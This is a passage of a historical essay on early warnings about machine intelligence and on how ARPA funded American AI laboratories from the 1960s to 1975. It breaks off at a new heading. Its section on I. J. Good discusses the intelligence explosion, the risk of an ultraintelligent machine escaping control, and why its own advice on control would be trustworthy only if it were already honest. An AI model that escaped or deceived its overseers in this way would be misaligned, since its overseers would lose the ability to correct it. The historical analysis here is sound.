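By then these worries had reached the business press. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) listed the fears that intelligent computers would relegate most people to a humiliating role and that the computer's neat decisions would tempt people to give up making important decisions themselves. The second fear is nearly what Wiener meant by laziness. An official in Washington could have met either idea without reading *Science*.

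### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's war machine is dangerous even though it can do only one thing. I. J. Good considered machines that could do every intellectual task people can do, including designing machines.

John von Neumann had come close to this idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves. Machines above that level could each build a more capable successor, and the process could become "explosive". He presented this as a fact about complexity and mentioned no danger.

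*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture that IBM issued from its research centre in June 1959, lists Good's employer as the Royal Naval Scientific Service. One of the first scientists to raise the possibility that AI might exterminate humanity was therefore working for the British navy. Good argued that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and that all the problems of science and technology would then pass to machines. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

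Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He had developed it in talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
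3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third statement follows from the first two, because Good defined the machine as better than people at everything intellectual. The fourth also assumes that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on an invented scale. If each new machine is 50 per cent better than the one before, the tenth successor has an ability of about 5,770. But if the first improvement adds 50, the next 25, the next 12.5 and so on, the total never passes 200. Both cases satisfy the first three statements.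 Good may have been right to expect something like the first case, but his definition does not prove it, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

Good's proviso also has a problem. He hoped the machine would tell people how to control it, but they could rely on its advice only if it was already inclined to help them and to be honest. Some of the control would therefore have to exist before anyone asked. His 1959 remark about giving machines the right aim was perhaps better, because people could act on it while building the machine. But he gave no method for doing so, and Wiener's war game shows how easily people might give a machine the wrong aim.

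#### Dates and costs

Good was unusually willing to give numbers. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, within a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989 (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past forecasts about AI). The guess assumed that someone would build the brain within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. He suggested that a machine good enough to start designing better ones would cost $100 million.

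In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) began from Turing's article on whether a computer could think, and described how such a machine might be built. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

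Good's central estimate was more than thirty times IPTO's whole budget for 1965, but even his highest figure was well below the cost of SAGE, the Air Force's air defence network, so the Defense Department could have afforded to try if it had believed him. A government that thought $500 million would buy the last invention humanity needed would presumably also have wanted to build it before the Soviet Union did, which would have made it harder to meet Good's condition that the machine be docile.

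Good's predicted dates were badly wrong, and he kept changing them. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years, and was calling for an association to study the subject. Expecting such machines was not eccentric at the time. Muehlhauser quotes Marvin Minsky, whose early work had military support, as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Sponsors could hear the forecast from scientists they were paying, usually without Good's warning.

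#### The machine that humanity needs

Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He then said that designing one would require understanding the human brain. He believed both that such a machine might be hard to control and that people should build it soon.

These beliefs are consistent, since someone who thought that humanity would probably destroy itself without help might accept a risky helper. But a sponsor who followed Good would have acted very differently from one who followed Wiener. Wiener had questioned whether people should hurry to use every new power, whereas Good wanted the machine early. An official who took both men seriously could have concluded that he should slow down, speed up or pay for research on machine goals. Only the research would have been acceptable to both men, but neither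 asked an agency to pay for it in the statements described here.

### What defence researchers wrote

At least one person in the American defence world read Good's paper. Good thanked "Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA" for the arduous task of typing it. IDA is the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the Pentagon. The acknowledgement shows that Good had help there between the first draft of April 1963 and the final version of May 1964, but not that anyone who controlled a budget read the paper. The table of contents would have given a busy official little reason to look for a warning. It lists about four pages on ultraintelligent machines "and their value", much longer sections on memory and meaning, and no section on control.

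Howard Campaigne's interest in the subject is much better documented. He worked for the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States. In *Time Is*, a paper he read to a military electronics conference on 16 September 1964, he asked how one might build a machine that showed intelligence. Ptak (2011) reports that the text comes from the agency's archives.

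Campaigne knew the technical work well. Minsky had listed what a thinking machine would need: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Campaigne judged that researchers had given respectable demonstrations of all of these except induction, which he called jumping to conclusions. He also calculated how much a good intermediate goal can shorten a search. If a problem has six unknowns with forty possible values each, a blind search has about four billion combinations to try. Finding three unknowns first and then the other three reduces this to 128,000.

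Campaigne cited Good on learning. He saw no reason why learning should have a limit, and he agreed with Good that, if it had none, a machine able to learn would be "the last invention man will ever have to make". He left out the condition that the machine must be docile. The omission may not be significant, because the work by Good in his bibliography is a May 1963 paper with a different title, which may not have stated the condition in the words Good published in 1965. Still, Good had written of extermination as early as 1959, and Campaigne repeated only the hopeful part of his view.

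The rest of the paper has no warning either. Campaigne used the legend of Roger Bacon, a medieval friar who built a talking brass head that smashed itself in frustration, to joke about defence projects and their delays. His bibliography runs to several pages and includes Samuel's checkers paper, but nothing by Wiener. Near the end he declared that if people could build a thinking machine, "then it must be done; it is a matter of self-respect", just as they had to climb Everest and reach the Moon. He added that they had needed to build a flying machine, whatever the arguments against it. He had earlier mentioned arguments that flying was impossible or against God's will, so he was probably answering people who doubted that machines could think, rather than people who feared that they would.

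Campaigne is a clear example of a defence official who knew Good's work, accepted its most ambitious part and publicly concluded that people must build the machine. His conference paper was not agency policy, however, and he may have had worries that he left out of a light-hearted talk.

A study group on the Air Force's future research also expected that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance" before 1980. J. C. R. Licklider reported this estimate in his March 1960 article "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Two years later, Licklider took charge of ARPA's computing money. The estimate is within two years of Good's guess of 1978, although the study group had a far less powerful machine in mind.

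The estimate matters because a warning about control makes sense only to someone who expects the machines to work. The Air Force's advisers expected that within about twenty years, and Licklider used their date to plan research. He reckoned that if machines could think alone by 1980, there might be five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it. He allowed that the fifteen might be 10 or 500, and expected them to be the most creative and exciting years in the history of human thought. He did not discuss in this passage what commanders should do once the machines could work without them.

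Licklider's partnership would still have addressed part of Wiener's concern. People would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while the computer did the routine work. In the invented war game, a commander working this way would see the 30 million deaths before he approved the strike, as long as he had time to look. Licklider could not have been answering Wiener's article, which came out two months after his own. His stated reason for the partnership was that people and computers would solve problems and make decisions better together. An agency could therefore fund computers that kept people in charge of the goals without anyone there having accepted, or even read, a warning about machines escaping control.

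## 1962 to 1969: how ARPA funded the large laboratories

J. C. R. Licklider took over ARPA's new computing office, IPTO, in October 1962. He had a secretary, about $14 million a year and one inherited contract. On his first day, officials from the Bureau of the Budget came to review a programme he had not yet begun. He recalled in the *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988) that they had a pleasant talk about what excited him and did not cut his funding.

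### What the Pentagon asked for

IPTO grew out of the Kennedy administration's wish for better command and control, the systems through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to study how computers could help. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes the study group's report of November 1961. The group took automated command and control as the Defense Department's ultimate goal, but thought that people commonly overrated what computers could yet do. It concluded that a commander's staff had to remain "the dominant information processing elements" for the time being. The group recommended research on programming, communication between people and machines, and more dependable hardware. It also wanted basic research on pattern perception, learning, problem solving and decision making, which together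 cover most of AI.

The founding study considered human involvement and reliability, both of which worried the critics of military computing. But the group wanted people involved because the machines were not good enough, a reason that would disappear as the machines improved. Wiener's concern that people would notice a wrong goal too late becomes more serious with better machines.

Licklider thought the computers of the day were unsuited to command and control. Most worked in batches, so a user handed in a program and waited for the result. He asked how anyone could direct a battle if he had to write the program in the middle of it. He wanted interactive computing, in which a person sits at a console and gets answers at once. Officials in the Secretary of Defense's office thought they had hired him to run command and control, but whenever he could, he got them to say "interactive computing"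 instead.

### How the office spent its money

Licklider had inherited a contract with the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off, which took seven or nine million dollars of the budget (by 1988 he could not remember which). That left five to seven million for everything else. He reckoned that a laboratory needed at least about $300,000 to do much, because it had to have a computer and people to run it, and that he could pay for about ten laboratories. He wanted several of them near one another, because nobody knew whether to believe a group working alone on something new. He also wanted to commit the money quickly, so that it could not "go away" after he left.

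A project often started with a visit. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Newell and Simon, was an assistant professor at Berkeley when Licklider visited to suggest he start an AI project. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), he guesses that his old teachers had recommended him. His proposals briefly stated what he thought was important and roughly how he would do it, "more than a handshake, but little more than a handshake". Other military offices handled the paperwork. Licklider believed that one project went from concept to contract in two weeks.

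ARPA could fund research without anyone outside the government approving the science. John McCarthy, who had worked with Licklider at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), applied for money soon after moving to Stanford in 1962. According to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), Licklider hesitated because the two had been too close, and McCarthy himself suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider did not, but eventually gave him a small contract, although he avoided funding BBN, his former employer, while he ran the office.

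Laboratories could largely decide how to use their ARPA money. ARPA never gave McCarthy everything he asked for, but it never told him what to leave out. Feigenbaum's contract was small and named particular questions, yet he felt free to switch to machine learning halfway through a year if that became the most exciting problem. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, considers this freedom the indispensable part of ARPA's contribution to AI.

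### Project MAC

Licklider's first big new contract was for Project MAC at MIT, in 1963. Its main purpose was time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among many users so quickly that they each seem to have it to themselves. Many people in the Pentagon would see the proposal, so Licklider wanted it to be "statesmanly". He also asked for interactive computing, good people and a summer study that would bring in researchers from across the industry. A further condition, which he did not want in writing, was that MIT's people would help him, for example by visiting his other contractors and by taking time off from research to think about where the whole field should go.

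Robert Fano wrote the proposal after two or three long talks with Licklider. Fano told the project's 25th anniversary meeting that the two men first agreed to it with a handshake. McCarthy had heard that Licklider "virtually forced the project on MIT", but Fano described a more equal arrangement. Both versions may be partly true, since Licklider needed a showpiece and MIT needed a bigger computer.

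The founders of Project MAC called it a project and not a laboratory because existing research groups joined it. MIT had a lot of freedom in choosing the groups, although Licklider insisted on some subjects, including AI. According to the National Research Council, the annual budget was $2.3 million, and roughly a third of it, about $770,000, went to AI with few specific objectives. When Marvin Minsky and McCarthy started MIT's AI work in the late 1950s, they asked the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. He agreed immediately and added six graduate students he did not know what to do with.

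Licklider's priority as sponsor was time-sharing, but many of the programmers in Minsky's AI laboratory were used to having a machine to themselves. McCarthy recalls that when the laboratory got its own computer, some of them threatened to destroy it if anyone made them share it. They eventually built a time-sharing system, which they called "incompatible" because MIT's existing one was called "compatible". The group also worked on computer chess. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* credits Richard Greenblatt of Project MAC with a program that beat a ranked player in a tournament. A chess player in mid-game has about 35 possible moves, so looking three moves ahead means considering 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 sequences. Greenblatt's program used rules of thumb to ignore most of them, as the Logic Theorist had done with proofs.

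### Stanford, Carnegie and SRI

McCarthy's first computer at Stanford, a gift from its manufacturer, was soon too small. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider at ARPA in 1964, approved a much larger laboratory. McCarthy estimated that its new computer cost about as much as paying thirty people for a year. The laboratory began five major team projects in 1965. McCarthy wanted to study robots and proposed to have one assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years, which proved far too optimistic. ARPA funded Stanford strictly for AI, so although the laboratory had to build a time-sharing system to do its work, it had no charter for research on time-sharing. It did not write papers about its innovations in that area, and some were lost.

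At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, ARPA supported computer science as a whole, as a "center of excellence", and did not fund Newell and Simon's AI work separately. The Air Force and ONR had funded that work modestly until the early 1960s. Newell later wrote that nothing like ARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was separate from Stanford University's AI laboratory, set up its AI centre in 1966. The centre's stated aim, which was more obviously military, was to develop automatons that could gather, process and transmit information "in a hostile environment". The researchers built a robot called Shakey and had to do basic research on vision, language and planning to make it work.

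### Civilian and commercial funders

Feigenbaum dealt with most of the possible sponsors and compared them for the Charles Babbage Institute. In the 1960s a typical National Science Foundation grant was $25,000 to $35,000 a year, and he could have expected at most about $75,000. Minsky's share of Project MAC was worth 22 to 31 typical grants. A small grant was enough for a theorist but not for a group building large experimental programs.

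The foundation's scoring system also put a young field at a disadvantage. Reviewers scored proposals from one (best) to five. In settled disciplines, successful proposals clustered at around 1.2, but computer scientists disagreed so much that proposals in their field averaged about three. A project that half the reviewers thought excellent and half thought terrible got a three, the same score as one that everyone thought mediocre. An ARPA manager could fund the divisive project despite the objections.

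The National Institutes of Health also relied on outside reviewers, and Feigenbaum's group had to set aside half a year for each grant renewal. Even so, he says the institutes gave his work more money over the years than ARPA did. Marvin Denicoff, an official at ONR, was willing to support AI, but only with small sums. According to Licklider, most of the other agencies were afraid to fund AI because they could not have defended doing so.

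IBM had already left the field. McCarthy told the Charles Babbage Institute that the company purged its AI work in 1959. One reason was that a philosopher on the staff thought AI could never work. The other, allegedly, was that machines as smart as people were bad for the company's image when it wanted to seem familiar and unthreatening to business customers. If that is right, IBM dropped AI partly because people found it frightening, but it was protecting its sales, a concern ARPA did not have, rather than responding to a scientist's warning.

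ARPA's informality disadvantaged those it left out. Critics complained of an "in" group, and Feigenbaum admitted that students of Newell, Simon, Minsky or Fano belonged to it. McCarthy could name only a few places that studied AI early without ARPA's money, among them Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Texas. Success also depended on one official's opinion. An interview with Minsky (Charles Babbage Institute, 1989) records that ARPA's attitude towards AI changed with its directors.

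### Neural networks

Neural networks were the main approach that missed out on this funding. Of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963, Kita counts four with budgets for AI: Newell's group, McCarthy's, Minsky's and the System Development Corporation. They worked mostly on symbolic topics, such as heuristics and symbol manipulation.

Neural networks also had a technical problem. A perceptron answers "yes" when its weighted total is above zero, and for some simple tasks no weights work. Suppose a card has two squares, and the machine must answer "yes" when exactly one of them has a mark. Call the weights for the squares a and b, and let c be a constant that the machine always adds. It then needs:

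- one mark: a + c > 0 and b + c > 0
- no marks, or two: c < 0 and a + b + c < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding those in the second gives a + b + 2c < 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all the conditions and the training never settles. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published much more general results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Extra layers between input and output remove the obstacle in this example, but researchers did not yet have a widely accepted way to train them.

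Minsky was hardly a neutral critic, because ARPA was funding his work on a rival approach, but that does not affect whether the algebra in *Perceptrons* is correct. The book cannot explain ARPA's preference for symbolic work, because Licklider had chosen the symbolic groups six years before it was published. Licklider does not seem to have been prejudiced against neural networks. He had used analogue computers to model the brain and had commented in detail on the manuscript of Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior*, which inspired early work on networks. He looked for the best people he could find, and several of those he already knew worked with symbols.

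ARPA may also have hurt neural networks indirectly. Licklider admitted that ARPA's budget gave others a reason to say that ONR, Rosenblatt's sponsor, needed no more money for computing. ONR's accounts might show whether Rosenblatt lost any funding as a result. On the evidence here, funding explains why symbolic AI grew so large better than why neural networks stalled. More money would have bought faster machines and more students, one of whom might have found a training method sooner, but it would not have removed the limits of a one-layer perceptron.

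### The verdict on machine translation

Machine translation was one of the first fields to receive military money. By the mid-1960s, its sponsors wanted to know whether the research was producing results. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA jointly sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the field's progress.

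The committee, under John Pierce of Bell Labs, compared machines with human translators on speed, accuracy and cost. It concluded in its 1966 report that the machines were slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive, and it saw no early prospect of useful machine translation. It still recommended continued support for the scientific study of language and for tools to help human translators, but American funding for machine translation itself largely ended.

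The cut did not spread to the rest of AI. In 1966 ARPA's laboratories were still growing, and SRI's AI centre was just starting. Jansen (2022), in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, links the first "AI winter", a general fall in funding, to the failure of machine translation, but dates it to the early 1970s.

The response to ALPAC's report shows that defence sponsors could act quickly on a scientific warning. They had requested it, it concerned their own spending, and the committee could test it by giving the same Russian text to a machine and a person. The sponsors could also carry out the remedy by signing fewer contracts. Wiener's warning had none of these advantages. No agency had asked for it, he offered no measurement, and nobody could test his worst case, a nuclear war. An official who acted on ALPAC's warning but not on Wiener's was not necessarily indifferent to danger, because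 he may have had no procedure for assessing a claim like Wiener's.

### Did military money shape what AI became?

Historians who emphasise the military's influence make different claims. Paul Edwards places AI inside the Pentagon's technological bubble and argues that Licklider's idea of interactive computing came fundamentally from military concerns with command and control. Johnnie Penn objects to the phrase "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for symbolic work, because it makes a military legacy look apolitical. Yarden Katz goes furthest, and sees the field as serving imperialism and capitalism as well as militarism. Jansen argues that AI's founders wrote manifestos and gave interviews partly to win over funders, and that their talk of godlike machines drew attention away from the military and economic interests behind the research.

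Haigh sets out the first three positions in Communications of the ACM but prefers his own view that the founders were boondogglers. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained in AI as a graduate student at MIT and wrote that if the field was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master". The Pentagon supported McCarthy for decades, although he had grown up in a communist family and visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s.

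If Edwards and his allies are right, ARPA should have chosen or redirected work because of military needs, and the results should differ from what a civilian sponsor would have funded. Some evidence supports this view. The Institute for Defense Analyses had listed pattern perception, problem solving and learning as research that command systems needed, and the laboratories worked on all of them. Licklider's own ideas also had a military source. "The Truly SAGE System", a paper he wrote for an Air Force study in 1957, reimagined the service's air defence network as a network of computer centres to help scientists think. Kita treats the paper as an origin of Licklider's later plans.

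Licklider also steered researchers. Douglas Engelbart of SRI, who studied how people work with computers, asked for a local machine and an interactive workstation. Licklider told him to use the System Development Corporation's time-shared computer in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart got little done in the first year. The episode supports Edwards's argument less than it seems to, because the delay owed more to Licklider's own enthusiasm for time-sharing than to military requirements. The 1961 study had not mentioned time-sharing, and early time-sharing systems could not support the graphic displays that a command post would need.

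If Haigh is right, researchers would have done much the same work for any sponsor who left them alone, and officers would have taken little interest in the results. McCarthy's account of his freedom fits this, as do the chess program and the programmers who threatened their computer. So does an episode from Licklider's time in the Pentagon, when an official in charge of some kind of inventory wanted his terminal connected to 24 databases. Licklider avoided this practical military need by telling the man that he would have all of that in ten years if the research succeeded. When Sutherland later had a working console, generals and admirals came to try it. He had to move it into a room big enough for only one person, because an admiral would not touch the keys while junior officers could see that he did not know what to do.

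Feigenbaum's work comes closest to a controlled comparison. ARPA paid for the start of Dendral, a program that analysed data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify substances. The National Institutes of Health later supported the same project. A military agency and a medical one were both willing to fund the same program, which supports Haigh's view. But the institutes also paid for a shared computer for AI research in medicine and biology, so the sponsor's purpose influenced which problems people applied the methods to.

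Researchers' testimony that they were free cannot settle whether ARPA shaped the field. A researcher feels free when his sponsor already likes what he wants to do, and Licklider had picked people whose interests suited him. Edwards could accept everything McCarthy said in his interview and still argue that ARPA shaped the field by choosing him. The best test would be to examine which proposals ARPA refused and why, but Aspray told McCarthy that the agency had kept only 56 cartons of records for 25 years of work and was not very good at keeping them.

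The participants might not have recognised the choice. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes Newell as saying that Licklider set out to create computer science on the understanding that it would benefit both the country and the military, and that these "did not have to be separated in those days". Military purposes probably explain why there was so much money in the 1960s and which broad subjects it went to, but little of what a programmer at MIT did from day to day. This makes a moral objection like Wiener's relevant, because he cared about who would own the results, but it gives less support to Katz's stronger claim that the techniques themselves served military ends.

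### Could a warning get through?

ARPA tended to recruit its managers from the research community, which probably made it easier for a funded colleague to raise a worry and harder for anyone else. Licklider was unusually well prepared to understand Wiener. In the *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* he describes himself as a "faithful adherent" of the weekly circle of 40 or 50 people that Wiener ran in Cambridge after the war. He also took the prospect of very capable machines seriously, and remembered expecting a considerable interval before "machines taking over". His 1960 article had proposed a partnership between people and computers for that interval.

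Licklider spent ARPA's money on making good use of that interval. The National Research Council, drawing on two historians of the office, lists what he and his immediate successors supported under the heading of AI: problem solving, language, pattern recognition, heuristic programming, theorem proving, graphics and "intelligent automata". None of these is research on how people would keep control when the interval ended, although Licklider was the official best placed to understand that problem. He may have thought it too early for such research, which was a sensible view given the machines of 1963.

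Researchers funded by ARPA had plenty of chances to raise concerns with its officials. Once a year, 20 or 30 principal investigators met for a few days to discuss science and help the officials plan the next year or two. Feigenbaum thought these were the best meetings he went to. But everyone there had accepted military money, which excluded anyone who refused it on principle, as Wiener had before his death in 1964. Some of the funded researchers were certainly afraid of war. According to McCarthy, Ed Fredkin, a programmer whom Licklider had hired and admired at BBN, left the firm because he expected a third world war and planned to move to the southern hemisphere. This was a private response to the danger, not a request to a sponsor, and he founded a company instead of moving.

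ARPA's managers depended on the good opinion of the researchers they funded. Licklider helped to choose Sutherland as his successor and called him "a true believer in the things I was a believer in". When Robert Taylor, who had no doctorate and no background in computer science, took over in 1966, the researchers were uneasy. ARPA calmed them by bringing in Larry Roberts, whom they knew and respected, as chief scientist. A manager who announced that AI was dangerous and needed restraint would have been arguing with his friends and probable future employers. Licklider went back to MIT and ran Project MAC from 1967 to 1970.

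Outsiders had a harder time getting money from ARPA. Licklider recruited a colonel to listen to the many strangers who asked for it. The colonel was to make them feel good but give them nothing unless they had something worthwhile, as about one in 30 or 40 did. The arrangement was reasonable because most of them were selling something, but a stranger with a serious warning would also have been sent to the colonel.

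One internal objection reached Licklider. An official in the Secretary's office wanted the money spent on something different, and told a younger man to write a letter saying that he saw no real value in the programme. The young man disliked the task and told Licklider about it. They agreed that it would be best to forget the letter, and Licklider never heard of it again. The episode is known only because an interviewer asked about it 25 years later. The objection was about the programme's usefulness, so it does not prove that anyone suppressed a warning of danger.

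## 1969 to 1976: sponsors demand military relevance and results

### Protests at MIT and Stanford

By 1969 the Vietnam War had turned many students and some of their teachers against military research at universities. At MIT, student activists wanted researchers to go on strike. Much of the faculty thought this naive and complained that it targeted the university as much as the government. According to the history website Bunk, the two sides compromised on a joint event on 3 and 4 March. Faculty members formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on the responsibilities of science. Students could attend the talks or strike.

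Later protests were rougher. The April Third Movement's *Historical Archive* recounts that on 16 May hundreds of demonstrators blockaded a counterinsurgency centre near Stanford and broke its windows. The centre belonged to SRI, which the university still owned. *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* (Sternhell, 1969) describes 375 demonstrators picketing the five entrances of MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, in November. Several hundred police in riot gear met them and made one arrest.

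None of these protests targeted an AI laboratory, although SRI also housed the group that built the robot Shakey. At MIT, however, antiwar protesters forced the programmers in Minsky's laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades. Haigh's account of this in Communications of the ACM draws on the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote that a "very determined solipsism reigned" in the laboratory. The programmers apparently continued their work.

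Like Wiener in 1947, the protesters distrusted the military as an owner of technology.

### The Mansfield Amendment

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) took effect on 19 November, two weeks after the clash at the Instrumentation Laboratory. Its Section 203, known as the Mansfield Amendment after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, barred the military from using money authorised by the Act for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The National Research Council links the amendment to public concern about the "military-industrial complex" and the military's dominance of academic science.

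The strict wording covered only the budget for fiscal year 1970. On 7 October 1970, section 204 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a much weaker test, which required only that the Secretary of Defense judge a project to have "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". This version applied to money from "this or any other Act", so it did not lapse at the end of the year. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) traces a permanent provision on defence research to it.

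Later accounts misstate or omit parts of this sequence. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, describes it as barring ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, and links it to the agency's change of name. The statutes show that Congress imposed the strict test in 1969 and relaxed it within eleven months, and both versions applied to the whole Defense Department. The National Research Council gives the right year but mentions only the strict wording, and writes that ARPA's managers then had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. After October 1970 the law no longer required that much, so managers who still demanded it were following their own judgement or their sense of what Congress would tolerate.

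### How the agencies applied the law

At Mansfield's request, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined how the department had carried out section 203. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* (June 1970) found that the department had told every project manager to write a statement of military relevance but had not explained what "direct and apparent" meant. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass with the right phrases.

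| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 |

The 434 disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of that year's basic research budget. The decisions depended heavily on who made them. The first Navy reviewers rejected five of 200 projects in general physics, and their superiors raised the number to 47. In the Air Force, a review team rejected 88 projects in astronomy and astrophysics, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them because he thought the reviewers did not know the field.

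Reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because any application was too remote. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped a study of migrating swans that was meant to prevent collisions with aircraft.

ARPA's director told a House committee that he had begun steering the agency towards important military work in late 1967, so the law only reinforced what he was already doing. GAO, however, thought ARPA had read the law more broadly than the services had and checked its projects less thoroughly. The auditors questioned a computing project at two universities, on which ARPA planned to spend nearly $9.6 million, because it was meant to give behavioural scientists better tools rather than solve a military problem. They suggested that the National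 Science Foundation might be a more suitable sponsor.

Some of the research GAO described could have raised fears about surveillance or concentrated power. ARPA had spent $865,000 on a computer archive of information about foreign countries to help predict international conflicts. The Air Force had paid for a study of violent social protest, based on nineteenth-century records, in the hope of predicting social change. In both cases the objection was that the work seemed to belong to the State Department, and nobody in these exchanges asked whether a government should have such tools. The Air Force panel even hoped the State Department would continue the protest study.

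#### The Biological Computer Laboratory

The services' cuts could be serious for a group without ARPA support. Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois had worked since 1958 on perception, self-organisation and the logic of living systems, largely with money from ONR and the Air Force. It lost that support in the early 1970s and closed in the middle of the decade. People who knew the laboratory have often blamed the Mansfield Amendment.

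That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. ONR used section 203 to drop a study of learning and problem solving that it had supported for 14 years, because the subjects were rats and primates and the work seemed too far from naval use. Von Foerster's research was at least as hard to connect with naval use. But the strict test covered only one year's money, and a sponsor who wanted to keep him could have used the looser wording afterwards. Whatever the cause, one of the main American heirs to Wiener's cybernetics lost his funding, while the large symbolic AI laboratories kept their sponsor.

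### Milestones and Heilmeier's questions

ARPA's computing office, IPTO, began tightening its supervision before the Mansfield Amendment could have had much effect. Larry Roberts, who became head of IPTO in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which he then had to justify to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. The National Research Council finds that funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but that demand for interim reports and tangible results grew.

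Stephen Lukasik directed ARPA from April 1971 to December 1974, by his own account in *DARPA Director Steven Lukasik* (2007). When Licklider returned to run IPTO in January 1974, he found that Lukasik would not accept a proposal without milestones, meaning dated targets for what a project would have achieved. Licklider recalls in Telepolis that Stanford had to completely restructure a proposal that had excellent ideas but no milestones. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

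He had a point, since nobody can promise to have an idea by a set date. But a sponsor that funds several years of work without any targets has little except the researchers' own opinion to judge progress by. McCarthy's forecast for his kit-building robot had been far too optimistic, and a new director might reasonably have wanted to know when to stop funding the work.

George Heilmeier, who had researched liquid crystal displays at RCA, succeeded Lukasik in January 1975. In a later interview, *DARPA Director George Heilmeier*, he describes finding much duplicated work in military electronics and bringing the three services together to reduce it. He is best known for the questions he put to anyone who wanted money, which people at the agency call his catechism. In the version commonly quoted today, applicants must explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how people do it now, what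 is new in their approach, who cares, what it will cost, how long it will take and how to check that it has worked.

The list also includes the question "What are the risks?" The other questions are about cost, time and tests, so this one most naturally means the risk that the project will fail. An applicant could have answered that his machine might be dangerous if it succeeded, but no question was specifically about that kind of danger.

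Heilmeier pressed Licklider to show what AI research did for the Defense Department. Licklider thought Heilmeier was "initially dead against AI" and wanted to understand it as a physicist understands a device, which was not possible. In April 1975 Licklider wrote to the heads of several laboratories he funded, including Feigenbaum at Stanford and Michael Dertouzos at MIT. In *Easter Message* (Licklider, 1975), he told them that ARPA's leadership was devaluing basic research in favour of work on the department's immediate problems.

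Licklider's message warned his contractors that his own superiors were a danger to their budgets, which shows that officials and researchers still talked frankly. A Stanford file that contains the message also has a list of AI's achievements and their users. A program for solving integrals had gone to the Naval Research Laboratory and NASA, and a robot arm to General Motors and several universities. The list would have helped anyone who had to show that AI was useful, but many of the users were civilian.

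DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary history, by contrast, credits Heilmeier with expanding major efforts in AI, stealth aircraft and space-based lasers. Both accounts could be true if he cut open-ended research and spent more on applications. Licklider came to think he should have been more patient with Heilmeier, who later promoted AI at Texas Instruments.

### Speech Understanding Research

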